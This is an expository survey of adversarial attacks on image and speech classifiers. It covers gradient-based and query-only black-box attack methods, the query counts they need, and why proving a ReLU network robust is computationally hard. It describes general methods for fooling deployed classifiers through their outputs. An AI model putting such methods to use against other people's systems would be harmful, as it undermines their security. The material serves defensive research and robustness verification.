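If the loss curves only gently, it is possible to work out how long the climb can last. Let M be the smoothness constant, which means that the gradient changes by at most M times the distance moved. Moving the input by s then gives

L(x + s) ≥ L(x) + g·s − (M/2)‖s‖²,

where the last term allows for the worst possible curvature. If the attacker moves by s = g/M, the loss rises by at least ‖g‖²/(2M).

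Now choose a tolerance τ and call a point flat if its gradient is shorter than τ. Every step from a point that is not flat raises the loss by at least τ²/(2M). If the loss can rise by at most Δ in total, the attacker reaches a flat point after at most

2MΔ/τ²

steps. The number of inputs, d, does not appear in this formula. With M = 10, Δ = 2.3 and τ = 1, the limit is 46 steps, whether the image has a thousand values or a million. Halving τ quadruples it.

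The budget hardly changes the argument. When a step would leave the permitted region, Π shortens it or changes its direction, and the loss still rises by at least (M/2)‖s‖², where s is the resulting move. With a budget, "flat" means that M‖s‖ is below τ, either because the slopes are small or because they point out of the permitted region.

An attacker can stop as soon as the label changes, so Δ only has to cover the rise in loss that guarantees a change. With K classes, the label must change once the correct class's probability falls below 1/K, because some other class is then more probable. With the usual logarithmic loss, this means a loss above ln K, which is 2.3 for CIFAR-10's ten classes and 6.9 for ImageNet's thousand. The attacker therefore either changes the label or reaches a flat point within 2MΔ/τ² steps.

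*Lower Bounds for Finding Stationary Points I* (Carmon, Duchi and colleagues, 2017) proves that no method can improve on this limit by more than a constant factor if only M and Δ are known about the function. This holds even for methods that make random choices and see every higher derivative at each point. The hard functions in the proof need more inputs as τ shrinks, because other methods can be faster when there are few inputs. One method mentioned in the paper takes a number of steps proportional to d, but that number grows more slowly than the limit as τ shrinks, if the function is smooth in a further sense.

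The same formula is consistent with the one-step theorems. In a random two-layer network with a smooth ψ, M is about 1/√d, while the gradient and the required change in output are both about 1. The limit is therefore about 2/√d steps, far below one.

The guarantee does not ensure that a practical attack succeeds, because a flat point may be a minor peak at which the network still labels the input correctly. In the worst case, the number of steps needed to get close to the highest loss grows exponentially with d. The guarantee also does not strictly apply to ReLU networks, which have no finite M because their slopes jump at the kinks. Its derivation assumes steps proportional to the gradient, whereas Mądry and colleagues moved every value by the same amount.

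### Where the number of inputs can return

M may depend on d even though d does not appear in the formula. For a linear classifier with weights w and the usual two-class logarithmic loss, M is at most ‖w‖²/4. If every weight is ±1/√d, then ‖w‖ = 1 and M is at most 0.25 at any image size. But if each weight keeps the magnitude it had for a 32 by 32 image while the image grows to 224 by 224, ‖w‖² rises 49-fold, and so does the upper bound on M.

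In this simple case the gradient also becomes seven times as long. The attacker can then set τ seven times as high, which divides the step limit by 49 and cancels the increase. In a deep network the increase may not cancel, because curvature can grow without the gradient growing enough to offset it. The step limit is then higher for larger images, though attackers may not need the extra steps.

The number of steps can also depend on d through the budget, as it does in Bubeck's bound for convex functions. A limit of 4/255 per pixel allows a change of Euclidean length up to √d × 4/255, which is 0.87 for the 32 by 32 image and 6.1 for the 224 by 224 photograph. A search of the larger region may therefore have to travel seven times as far.

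A sign step moves every value at once, so its Euclidean length grows as √d, as does the length the budget allows. Steps of 2 brightness levels therefore cross a budget of 8 levels in four steps at any resolution. The larger region also contains more damaging perturbations, because in a random network the length needed to do damage stays constant while the length allowed grows.

The slopes may still change more over the longer distance, which would make a single step less accurate. How much less accurate depends on M multiplied by the distance. In the random two-layer network, M shrinks as 1/√d while the distance allowed by a per-pixel budget grows as √d, so their product stays the same. For trained networks, there is no such theorem about how M changes with image size, so the number of steps needed has to be found by experiment.

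### Restarting from 100,000 points

Even a few gradient steps would be of little use if most starting points led to local maxima with low loss. To test this, Mądry and colleagues ran projected gradient ascent from 100,000 random starting points within the budget around each of five MNIST digits and five CIFAR-10 images, continuing each run until the loss stopped rising. They tested both ordinary networks and networks trained on multi-step attacks.

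For each image and network, the runs ended at similar losses, with no outliers. In a smaller set of 20 runs per image, the loss levelled off after a few steps. Training on multi-step attacks made the final losses much lower, but they remained tightly clustered.

The runs found different peaks. Their end points were almost as far apart as random points within the budget, and the directions to them were nearly at right angles. Along a straight line between two end points, the loss dipped in the middle but stayed well above its value at a random point. The loss therefore has many separate peaks of similar height, and it hardly matters which one an attacker reaches.

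Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no attack using only gradients of the loss would find much higher peaks in the loss than their attack, projected gradient ascent. If so, a network that withstands projected gradient ascent should withstand every first-order attack. They compared this to cryptography, where a proof of security usually covers only attackers with a realistic amount of computing time.

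They acknowledged that the experiment does not rule out much higher, isolated peaks. Random starts are a poor way to find such peaks when the input has many dimensions. Suppose every run that started inside a certain box reached a higher peak, and the box covered 99 per cent of the range the budget allows for each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image. The box would still contain only about one in 26 trillion of the possible starting points, so 100,000 runs would almost certainly miss it.

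Attacks can also end with similar losses even though only some of them change the label. Suppose one perturbation gives the correct class a probability of 40 per cent and two other classes 30 per cent each. The label is still correct, and the loss is 0.92. Another perturbation gives the correct class 45 per cent and a wrong class 50 per cent, which makes the label wrong but gives a lower loss of 0.80. An attacker who tries only to increase the loss may therefore prefer the first perturbation.

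*Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) examines four CIFAR-10 images for which projected gradient ascent found no misclassified input, even with 200 steps and 20 restarts. An attack that targeted each wrong label in turn succeeded on all four. The loss around these images was fairly smooth, but in much of the permitted region, following the gradient led away from the misclassified inputs.

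In the restart experiment, the attacker rarely got stuck at an unusually low loss on these networks, even though the loss had separate peaks. The experiment used only ten images, each with at most 3,072 values, and did not vary their resolution, so it does not establish whether the same would be true at 150,528 values.

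## Attacks that see only the model's outputs

Companies often let outsiders use a model without releasing its weights. An attacker can submit images and read the scores, but cannot run a backward pass. An attack that uses only outputs is called a zeroth-order attack, and each submitted image is called a query. For an image with d input values, measuring the slope for each value separately takes d + 1 queries per gradient. An attacker can nudge the image in random directions instead, but in the worst case this takes about d times as many steps as using the true gradient. Practical attacks need far fewer queries than that, because an attacker rarely needs the whole gradient.

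### A slope along a random direction

The attacker picks a list u of d random signs, each +1 or −1 with equal probability, and moves every value of the image x up or down by a tiny amount h accordingly. Two queries then give the slope of the loss along u:

s = (L(x + hu) − L(x)) / h ≈ g_1 u_1 + g_2 u_2 + ... + g_d u_d,

where g is the unknown gradient. The two-point estimate of the gradient is ĝ = s u.

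Entry i of this estimate is s u_i, which expands to g_i u_i² plus a term g_j u_j u_i for every other value j. The first term equals g_i because u_i² = 1. The other terms average to zero because u_j u_i is +1 as often as −1. The estimate is therefore right on average for all d slopes, although it takes only two queries.

A single estimate is still almost entirely noise. Its squared length is s² × d, because u has d entries of size 1. The average of s² is ‖g‖², the squared length of the gradient, since the cross terms cancel again. The estimate's average squared length is therefore d‖g‖², and its average squared error is

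average of ‖ĝ − g‖² = (d − 1)‖g‖².

For the 224 by 224 photograph, the estimate is typically 388 times as long as the true gradient and points almost at right angles to it.

Averaging q estimates made with different random signs divides the squared error by q. Bringing the error down to the size of the gradient itself takes about d directions, which is no cheaper than measuring each slope separately. The attacker can instead follow each rough estimate for a very short distance and let the errors cancel over many steps. If the attacker moves by ηĝ and the loss has smoothness constant M, the loss rises on average by at least

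η‖g‖² − (M/2)η² d‖g‖².

The best step size, η = 1/(Md), guarantees a rise of ‖g‖²/(2Md), d times smaller than the rise from a step along the true gradient. The limit on the number of steps needed to reach a flat point therefore grows from 2MΔ/τ² to 2dMΔ/τ², and it now applies to the average number of steps. In the earlier example, the 46 gradient steps become 6.9 million steps for the photograph, each requiring two queries.

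### Lower limits on the number of queries

Mathematicians have studied the required number of evaluations most closely for convex functions. Let R be the distance from the starting point to the lowest point, a the required precision, and Q = MR²/a. The best gradient methods for smooth convex functions need about √Q gradients. Gasnikov and colleagues cite a theorem by Yurii Nesterov and Vladimir Spokoiny that a method using two-point estimates needs about d√Q function values.

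For a long time nobody knew whether a cleverer method could avoid the factor d when the values are exact. Counting bits does not settle the question, because one exact real number can hold unlimited information. *Near-Optimal Deterministic Exact-Value Complexity for Smooth Convex Optimization* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proved that methods without randomness cannot avoid the factor at moderate precision. An automated research system built on the model GPT-5.6 Sol did nearly all of the work.

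The proof uses an opponent who fills in the details of the function while answering the method's queries. The function depends on a chain of hidden directions, and its values reveal nothing about a later direction until the method has made progress along the earlier ones. The opponent waits until the method has submitted about d/4 points, then chooses the next hidden direction at right angles to all of them. The earlier answers didn't depend on that direction, so they remain correct for the finished function. The method therefore needs a number of queries proportional to d for each direction, and it needs about √Q directions to reach the required precision.

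Gasnikov and colleagues report a similar lower bound that also covers randomised methods. It grows as d√Q until it reaches about d², where other strategies become possible, such as reconstructing a quadratic function completely from about d² values. *Near-Optimal Exact-Value Zeroth-Order Complexity for Smooth Strongly Convex Optimization* (2026) finds that the factor d remains even if the function curves upwards by at least a fixed amount in every direction. For convex functions with kinks, the known lower bounds are close to d² in high dimensions, and *Near-Optimal Lower Bounds for Randomized Algorithms in Exact Value Zeroth-Order Convex Optimization* (2026) proves a nearly optimal one for randomised methods.

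*Optimal rates for zero-order convex optimization* (Duchi, Jordan and colleagues, 2014) studies losses that vary at random from one observation to the next, as when each observation uses a different training example. A method that can evaluate the loss on the same example at two points needs about d times as many steps as one that uses gradients, and no such method can improve on this by more than a constant factor. If the method gets only one value per example, the number of steps grows at least as d².

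| Convex setting | Gradients needed | Observations needed without gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth function, exact values | √Q | d√Q |
| Random loss, two values per example | 1/a² | d/a² |
| Random loss, one value per example | 1/a² | at least d²/a² |

The table leaves out constant factors. Two values from the same example share most of their randomness, which cancels when the method subtracts one from the other. Independent noise remains after the subtraction, and dividing by a small h magnifies it. *Sharp Minimax Rates for Highly Smooth Strongly Convex Zeroth-Order Optimization* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proved that if every value has independent noise, the number of values needed grows as d², even for very smooth, strongly convex functions. Most image classifiers return the same scores each time they process the same image, so the exact-value results fit them better.

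The exponent of d also depends on the shape of the search region. Gasnikov and colleagues report that the factor falls from d to about √d if the region limits the sum of the sizes of all changes instead of their Euclidean length. For the photograph, the factor falls from 150,528 to about 388.

A factor of d grows much more slowly than a factor of 2^d. Enlarging the photograph to 448 by 448 pixels multiplies the worst-case number of queries by about four, the same increase that an exhaustive key search sees when the key is only two bits longer.

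Attack losses are not convex, so the guarantees about reaching the lowest point do not apply. The limit on the number of steps needed to reach a flat point still applies if the loss is smooth. The lower bounds describe the hardest function in a class, so a particular network may be much easier to attack.

### From millions of queries to thousands

In 2017, Pin-Yu Chen and colleagues published ZOO, an early zeroth-order attack that estimates each slope by querying the model with one input value slightly raised and then slightly lowered. *AutoZOOM* (Tu, Ting and colleagues, 2018) tested ZOO on 50 ImageNet photographs of 268,203 values each, using a random wrong label as the target. To save queries, the attack searched for a small pattern of about 3,100 values and enlarged it to fit the photograph. It still needed 2.2 million queries on average and succeeded on only 76 per cent of the images.

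In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018), Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues instead estimated the gradient from random directions and used the estimate in ordinary gradient attacks. Tu and colleagues' attack, AutoZOOM, also uses random directions, making a single two-point estimate per step until it first succeeds. With the same enlarged patterns as ZOO, it fooled the network on all 50 photographs after an average of 14,229 queries, 156 times fewer than ZOO. Its first successful perturbations were about three times as large as ZOO's.

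Both attacks searched over the same number of dimensions, so dimension does not explain the difference. One likely reason is that ZOO used 256 queries to update 128 dimensions, while AutoZOOM used two queries to update every dimension. AutoZOOM's updates were much less accurate, but they moved the image further per query.

Square Attack uses random search instead of estimating a gradient. It changes a randomly placed square of the image by as much as the budget allows and keeps the change if the loss improves. The squares shrink as the search goes on. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) reported that the attack needed 1.8 to 3 times fewer queries on ImageNet than the sign-testing attack of Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly, when any wrong label counted as a success.

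Square Attack was still competitive in 2026. *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision* (2026) compared it with a newer method on Inception-v3, the network Tu and colleagues used in their ImageNet test. Square Attack needed fewer queries on average, although the newer method needed significantly fewer on difficult images. Even on the hardest 5 per cent of images, Square Attack averaged 2,779 queries, about 1 per cent of the number of input values.

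### Changing the number of dimensions

Ruan, Xiong and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Learn by Zeroth-Order Oracle*, tested how dimension affects attacks on a single network for MNIST digits. The images stayed at 28 by 28 pixels, but the attacker chose the perturbation on a grid of 49, 98, 196, 392, 588 or 784 numbers, and the smaller grids were enlarged to fit the image. For each size, they averaged the number of steps to the first success over 100 images. An ordinary attack with random directions needed many more steps as the dimension grew.

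This test isolates the effect of dimension better than a comparison between image collections, because the network and the images stay the same. However, it covers only a 16-fold range, and a coarser grid also makes the perturbation smoother, which can itself help the attacker.

Tu and colleagues' results suggest that the number of dimensions searched matters more than the number of input values. The table gives AutoZOOM's averages when it enlarged its patterns by simple interpolation, with the same initial setting on all three collections.

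| Images | Input values | Numbers searched | Queries to first success | Queries per number searched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 196 | 612 | 3.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 192 | 624 | 3.2 |
| ImageNet | 268,203 | about 3,100 | 14,229 | 4.6 |

CIFAR-10 images have four times as many values as MNIST digits, but the attack searched over almost the same number of dimensions and needed almost the same number of queries. The networks and targets differ, so the similarity in query counts may be partly luck. When Tu and colleagues generated the patterns with an autoencoder, a network trained to compress and rebuild images, the attack needed only 259 queries on CIFAR-10 and 510 on MNIST.

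Searching fewer dimensions also saved more queries on some datasets than on others. Compared with searching over every input value, the autoencoder saved 35 to 40 per cent of queries on MNIST and CIFAR-10, although it cut the dimensions by factors of 4 and 16 respectively. On ImageNet it saved at least 95 per cent, and the full-size search did not succeed within 200,000 queries.

### Why a rough direction is often enough

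The worst-case bounds apply to finding the lowest point of a function, but an attacker only needs to change the label within the budget. The linear classifier from earlier has weights of ±1/√d and gives an image a score of 2. If the budget allows a perturbation of Euclidean length 0.01√d, the typical change per value is 0.01 at any image size.

The attacker measures the slopes along m random directions at right angles to each other, then moves along the best combination of them. Each unit of length lowers the score by about √(m/d), so a perturbation of the maximum allowed length lowers it by about 0.01√m. The factor d cancels because the maximum length grows in proportion to √d. Reducing the score to zero therefore takes about 40,000 directions, whether the photograph has 150,528 values or 602,112. If the maximum Euclidean length stayed the same, m would have to grow in proportion to d.

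Ordinary networks can need far fewer directions. Carlini and Wagner's attack on photographs with 268,203 values needed perturbations with an average Euclidean length of 0.96, while a limit of 8/255 per value allows a length of up to 16.2, about 17 times as long. By the √(d/m) rule of Fawzi and colleagues, about 940 random directions should be enough. This estimate is rough because it treats the network as nearly linear and ignores the limit on individual values, but it is not far from the query counts of recent attacks.

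Well-chosen patterns can do better than random directions. Convolutional filters combine neighbouring pixels, so changing a whole patch in the same direction can have a large effect, while random changes within the patch mostly cancel out. *Evaluation of Four Black-box Adversarial Attacks and Some Query-efficient Improvement Analysis* (2022) cites these filters as one reason Square Attack uses squares. The 2026 comparison found that Square Attack's starting pattern was less efficient against a vision transformer, which is not built around such filters.

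Smooth patterns also help an attacker who sees only the winning label and no scores. Such an attacker can search along the boundary between two labels, where the direction of a small nudge determines the label. Garcia, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Hard-label Manifolds*, modified two such attacks to search over smaller patterns and then enlarge them. Against networks trained to resist attacks, this reduced the number of queries by up to 28 per cent for one attack and 76 per cent for the other.

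### Effective dimension

The loss may also curve in far fewer than d directions. The calculation for the two-point estimate allowed for the greatest possible curvature, M, in all d directions. But with random nudges, the number of steps depends roughly on the sum of the curvatures over d perpendicular directions. If the loss curves in only r of them, this sum is at most rM, and the number of steps grows with r instead of d. Researchers call a number like r the effective dimension.

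Gasnikov and colleagues suggest that this may explain why MeZO, a method that fine-tunes language models using two-point estimates, works. With about a billion weights to adjust, a literal factor of d would make the method too slow to be practical. They stress that this is a hypothesis and does not follow from the theorem.

Ruan and colleagues found some support for the idea in image attacks. They trained a small network to predict from earlier steps which pixels were worth nudging more. Its choices brought the estimated gradient closer to the true one, and the savings grew with the number of dimensions. The method helped less on an artificial classification task, and they suspect this was because the gradient directions there were more random.

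*A Zeroth-Order Block Coordinate Descent Algorithm for Huge-Scale Black-Box Optimization* (Cai, Lou and colleagues, 2021) proves that for certain convex functions where only s of the d slopes are not zero, the number of queries grows roughly in proportion to s and only logarithmically with d. The method divides the input values into random blocks and works on one block at a time. It measures the slope along a limited number of random directions within the block, then looks for a gradient with few non-zero entries that fits the measurements.

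They used it to attack a network that recognises spoken commands. Each one-second clip is 16,000 numbers, but the attack changed a wavelet representation, which describes how strongly each of 111 frequencies is present at each moment, so it had 1,776,000 numbers to search over. The attack produced a chosen wrong command in 97.9 per cent of cases, after 7,073 queries on average. The added noise sounded like a slight hiss, and its peak was about half as high as the clip's.

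The count of 1.776 million wavelet numbers overstates the difficulty, because a clip with 16,000 values can vary in only 16,000 independent ways. Even so, the attack used fewer than half as many queries as the clip has values. In a separate test that counted any wrong command as a success, changing the clip's values directly took 894 queries, but the added noise was louder than the speech. Searching over the wavelet numbers, of which there are 111 times as many, took 2,502 or 3,452 queries, depending on the step size, and the noise was much quieter.

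### Using what other models reveal

An attacker can also build a perturbation using exact gradients from a substitute model, then submit it to the target. The perturbation often fools the target too. This avoids the factor d, but Tu and colleagues warn that the success rate can fall sharply when perturbations transfer poorly between models.

Newer attacks combine the two approaches. *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models* (2026) describes several that learn from substitute models in advance and use queries only to adapt what they have learned. One, DifAttack, trains an autoencoder on pairs of original and attacked images to separate the features that fool a network from those that determine how the image looks. It then searches only over the features that fool the network.

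Such preparation can almost eliminate the need for queries. *Latent Danger Zone* (2025) trains an image generator before the attack. On ImageNet, the attack made DenseNet-169, a convolutional network, give 93.7 per cent of images a chosen wrong label, with an average of 2.12 queries. On DeiT-Base, a transformer, it succeeded on 64.1 per cent with an average of 60 queries. Two queries reveal the slope along only one direction, so nearly all the information about how to change the image must have come from the earlier training.

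## Proving that no damaging input exists

An attacker needs to find only one damaging input, but a defender who wants a guarantee must prove that no input within the budget is damaging, a task called verification. Failed attacks do not prove this, because gradient ascent can stop at a local maximum and miss a damaging input elsewhere. Algorithms can determine exactly whether a ReLU network has a damaging input within the budget, but every known method takes exponential time on some networks.

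### What a proof has to cover

*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) defines exact verification as deciding whether g(x) ≤ τ for every input x in a box, where g is the network's output and τ is a threshold. For an image classifier, g can be the score of a wrong class minus the score of the correct one, with τ = 0, and each wrong class needs a separate check.

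A single input with g(x) > τ proves that a network is unsafe, and anyone can check it with one model evaluation. To prove that the network is safe, a verifier must show that g(x) ≤ τ for all of the infinitely many possible inputs.

Testing cannot prove that no damaging input exists. If each of the 784 pixel values in an MNIST digit may move up or down by the full budget, the box of permitted images has 2^784 corners, or about 10^236. Even testing every corner would not be enough, because a network's score can peak inside the box.

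Proving that a linear classifier has no damaging input takes no more work than attacking it, because if the perturbation given by the gradient's signs fails, all the others do too. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) reports that the standard verification problems also have fast solutions for networks of any depth whose units all compute the identity, because such a network is linear. Verification becomes hard when the units are ReLUs, because of the kink in the ReLU function.

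### Counting linear pieces

A ReLU unit is on when its input is positive and off otherwise. The network is linear across all inputs that produce the same pattern of on and off units. These inputs form a piece with flat sides, and linear programming, a standard optimisation method, quickly finds the highest score within it. A verifier can therefore solve the problem exactly by doing this for every piece that overlaps the permitted box.

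With one hidden layer and two inputs, each unit switches on or off along a straight line. Two lines can cut the plane into four pieces, and a third line can raise the number to seven. With d inputs, each unit switches along a flat surface of d − 1 dimensions, and n units make at most

C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + ... + C(n, d)

pieces, where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i units out of n. For small d, this grows roughly as n^d. Later layers can cut each piece again. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2026), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, give a limit of order n^((l−1)d) for a network of l layers with at most n units in each hidden layer. They count the output as a layer, so a two-layer network has one hidden layer.

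The table compares this limit with the exact maximum for one hidden layer of 100 units.

| Inputs d | Limit, 100^d | Exact maximum number of pieces |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10,000 | 5,051 |
| 3 | 1,000,000 | 166,751 |
| 10 | 10^20 | 1.9 × 10^13 |
| 784 | 10^1568 | 1.3 × 10^30 |

Going from two inputs to three multiplies the number of pieces by 33, whereas an extra key bit only doubles the number of keys. But the number of pieces stops growing once there are as many inputs as units, because 100 units have only 2^100 on/off patterns. The upper limit of 10^1568 for MNIST's 784 inputs is therefore correct but far too high. Even so, a computer solving a million linear programs a second would need about 40 million billion years to check 2^100 pieces.

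Depth can produce many straight pieces even with only one input. Two ReLU units can compute a tent-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 as the input goes from 0 to 1. Feeding the output into another copy doubles the number of pieces, so 20 copies in a row give about a million pieces with 40 units.

### A logic problem inside a network

A verifier does not have to check every piece, but no method can be fast on every network unless a large family of famously hard problems also has fast solutions. The proof uses 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true or false for each variable satisfies every clause in a logical formula. Each clause, such as "a or b or not c", has three conditions and is satisfied when at least one of them holds.

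Soltanalian turns a formula with m clauses into a network with one hidden layer. Each variable becomes an input between 0 and 1. Each of a clause's three conditions gets a value v, which is the variable's input, or one minus that input if the clause contains "not". The clause then contributes

(2/3) × [ReLU(v_1 − 1/2) + ReLU(v_2 − 1/2) + ReLU(v_3 − 1/2)] − ReLU((v_1 + v_2 + v_3)/3 − 1/3)

to the output. If all inputs are 0 or 1, each condition that holds adds 1/3, and the last unit subtracts any excess over 1/3. A satisfied clause therefore contributes exactly 1/3, and an unsatisfied one contributes nothing. Soltanalian proves that fractional inputs offer no advantage, because rounding each of them to 0 or 1 never lowers the output.

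The network's highest output is therefore m/3 if the formula has a solution, and at most (m − 1)/3 if it does not. A verifier that can distinguish these two cases can therefore decide whether the formula has a solution. Soltanalian checked the construction on 18 random formulas, using networks of 72 to 188 units, which were small enough for an exact optimiser. The highest outputs matched the prediction to within rounding error.

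3-SAT is NP-complete, which means that a proposed solution is quick to check and that a fast method for finding solutions would give a fast method for every other problem whose solutions are quick to check. The basic question for ReLU networks is whether any input in a given set leads to an output in a given set. Wurm credits Guy Katz and colleagues (2017) and Sälzer and Lange with establishing that this question is NP-complete. Proving that no such input exists is co-NP-complete, and researchers don't expect every safe network to have a short proof of safety that is quick to check.

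Whether NP-complete problems have fast solutions is the P versus NP question, which was still open in December 2026. *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on computer scientists Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch's blog Computational Complexity, advises readers not to expect AI to settle it soon.

A rough estimate can be just as hard to compute. Froese and colleagues prove that approximating a ReLU network's maximum output within any multiplicative factor is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as the NP-complete problems. The difficulty arises when the maximum might be exactly zero. An estimate within a factor of a million must still be zero if the maximum is zero and positive if it is positive, so computing the estimate is enough to determine whether the network ever gives a positive output.

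Another possible shortcut is the network's Lipschitz constant, the most its output can change per unit of distance the input moves. If a score is 2 above the threshold and the constant is 4, no perturbation shorter than 0.5 can bring it down to the threshold. But Froese and colleagues prove that computing this constant is also NP-hard, and that even approximating it is NP-hard for networks with two or more hidden layers. They also found that one version of the constant is quick to compute for networks designed so that the output is a convex function of the input.

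### Why attacks are still cheap

These theorems also limit attackers. When a network is built from a logic formula, finding a damaging input means finding a solution to the formula, and no known attack does this quickly for every formula.

Random values satisfy 87.5 per cent of the clauses on average, so an attacker who guesses an input to such a network typically gets about that share of the output it would give if every clause held. But a theorem by Johan Håstad implies that it is NP-hard to distinguish formulas whose clauses can all hold at once from those in which at most 90 per cent can. Following the gradient may bring the attacker close to the threshold without reliably getting them past it.

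Ordinary image networks are much easier to attack because damaging inputs lie close to most images, in many directions. The hardness theorems show only that some networks are difficult, and Soltanalian explicitly does not claim that typical trained networks are. The theorems also concern methods that must always give the right answer. A verifier has to meet that standard because its answers aren't proofs if it is wrong about even one network in 100, whereas an attack that works on 99 images out of 100 is a success.

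When a network is fragile, a gradient attack also answers the verification question, because the damaging input it finds proves that the network is unsafe. Verification is slow when attacks fail, either because the network is safe or because its errors are hard to find.

### Networks with few inputs

The logic problem needs one network input for each variable, so it leaves open whether verification is easy when d is small. Small d matters because real images may vary in far fewer independent ways than they have pixels. Checking every piece takes polynomial time for a fixed d, but the exponent grows with d. A much better method would take time F(d) × N^c, where N is the length of the network's description, F can be any computable function and c is a fixed number. Each extra input would then multiply the time by a factor that does not depend on the network's size.

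Froese and colleagues cite a method for checking whether a network with d inputs and one hidden layer of n units ever gives the same output for two different sets of input values. Its running time is (d + 1)^d multiplied by a fixed power of n. With three inputs, (d + 1)^d is only 64.

Froese and colleagues found strong evidence that no such method exists for verification. They started from the clique problem, which is to decide whether n people include k who are all friends with each other. *Computational Complexity* gives the example of finding 300 mutual friends on Facebook, for which nobody knows a method significantly faster than trying every group of 300. Froese and colleagues converted a variant of this problem into a ReLU network with one hidden layer, which gives a positive output for some input exactly when the clique exists. The network's number of inputs is proportional to k, however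 many people there are.

A problem is W[1]-hard if a method that solves it in time F(d) × N^c would lead to a method for finding cliques in time of the same form. Verification is W[1]-hard for networks with one hidden layer. With more hidden layers, it is hard for higher levels of the same hierarchy, which researchers believe contain harder problems. If the number of layers is unlimited, deciding whether the output is ever positive is NP-hard even with a single input.

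In a revision dated 3 September 2026, Froese and colleagues also concluded that going through all the pieces is essentially the best possible method. Their conclusion relied on an assumption that OpenAI and Anthropic disproved the following month.

### After the Exponential Time Hypothesis

In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), under which every method for solving 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps on some formulas with n variables, where c is a positive constant. Researchers have since shown in many papers that, assuming ETH, other problems also take a long time to solve.

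OpenAI published a refutation on 26 October 2026. As Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains, its algorithm takes about

2^(C n log log n / √(log n))

steps, where C is a constant. As n grows, the exponent becomes an ever smaller fraction of n, so it eventually falls below cn for any choice of c. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives an independent refutation, whose core algorithm an internal Claude model had found on 16 October without human input.

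The new algorithms do not make verification faster in practice. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that even the faster version of OpenAI's algorithm is an exhaustive search unless the formula has at least 2^131,071 variables and clauses, which is more than any computer could store.

The refutation does remove the support for one of the theoretical claims about verification.

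| Claim | Assumption behind it | Status of the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| No polynomial-time method verifies every network or approximates its maximum | P ≠ NP | Open |
| No method takes time F(d) × N^c | FPT ≠ W[1] | Open |
| With a fixed number of layers, the exponent of n must grow in proportion to d | ETH | False |

The claim in the last row may still be true. Computational Complexity points out that a consequence of ETH can hold even if ETH is false, and that the new algorithm does not speed up NP problems in general. For example, it does not help with the travelling salesman problem, because translating that problem into 3-SAT adds too many variables.

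FPT ≠ W[1] is the assumption that no method for finding cliques takes time F(k) × n^c. Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*, explains that ETH implied this assumption, so ETH's refutation removes one reason to believe it but does not contradict it. W[1]-hardness is still evidence that the exponent of n must grow with d, but it does not show how fast. For instance, it would allow a method that takes time n^√d. With 1,000 units and 16 inputs, n^√d is only 10^12, compared with 10^48 for n^d.

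A newer assumption, proposed by Szeider and described by Molter, would restore the stronger claim. It concerns a clique problem in which the people stand in a grid of k rows and k columns, and the task is to choose one from each row so that all those chosen are friends. Trying every choice takes k^k, or 2^(k log k), attempts, and the assumption is that no method can make this last exponent grow more slowly than k log k. The new 3-SAT algorithms are not known to contradict it. If it is true, the exponent of n in the ordinary clique problem must grow in proportion to k. Because Froese and colleagues' conversion keeps the number of inputs proportional to k, the exponent for verification would then have to grow in proportion to d.

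How verification time grows with the size of the network is a separate question, and an assumption older than ETH gives nearly as strong a limit on that growth. In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (2026), Brunner, Demaine and colleagues recommend the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt proposed in 1990. Under this hypothesis, no method solves every formula of length L in about 2^(L^0.99) steps, or in about 2^(L^c) steps for any other fixed c below 1. The new algorithms are not that fast, so they don't refute it. Brunner and colleagues prove that similar limits apply to any problem into which 3-SAT can be translated without much increase in size. Soltanalian's construction uses only four units per clause, so under this hypothesis no exact verifier can handle every network of size s in about 2^(s^0.99) steps.

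### Random noise in the weights

The networks in these proofs have carefully chosen weights such as 2/3 and −1, whereas training produces irregular ones. Verification might be hard only when the weights are set this precisely, in which case adding a little random noise to them would make it easy. The simplex method for solving linear programs behaves similarly. It takes exponential time on specially constructed problems but is fast on average after small random changes to them.

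Soltanalian proved in July 2026 that noise does not make verification easy in this way. An opponent chooses a network with weights between −1 and 1, and each weight then receives independent random noise with a standard deviation of 2^−11 (about 0.0005). If some exact verifier were fast on average for every such network, randomised algorithms could quickly solve every problem in NP, which most researchers think is impossible. This assumption is different from ETH, so the refutation does not affect it.

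The proof works only if the noise can't change the answer. In the basic construction, a single unsatisfied clause lowers the highest output by only 1/3, and noise across thousands of weights could change it by more. Soltanalian therefore uses the formulas from Håstad's theorem, in which either all the clauses can be satisfied together or at least a tenth of them must fail. With m clauses, the highest output is then either 20m/60 or at most 18m/60, so a threshold of 19m/60 leaves a margin of m/60 on both sides.

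For a logic problem with m clauses, the margin is about 0.017m, while the noise moves the output by at most about 0.009m on average. The chance that noise changes the correct answer is at most e^(−m/8), or about 1 in 270,000 for 100 clauses. A fast verifier for the noisy networks would therefore solve the original logic problems almost every time.

The theorem still concerns networks an opponent has chosen. It does not rule out that noise helps a particular verifier or that training tends to produce networks that are easy to verify.

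### How verifiers avoid checking every piece

Practical verifiers try to prove large parts of the permitted region safe in a single step. The simplest technique, interval bound propagation, starts with the lowest and highest permitted value of each input and computes a range for every unit, layer by layer. In a fully connected network this takes about as much computation as two model evaluations, whatever the value of d. If the output's range stays below the threshold, the network is safe. If not, the result is inconclusive, because the computed range is often much wider than the range of outputs the network can actually produce.

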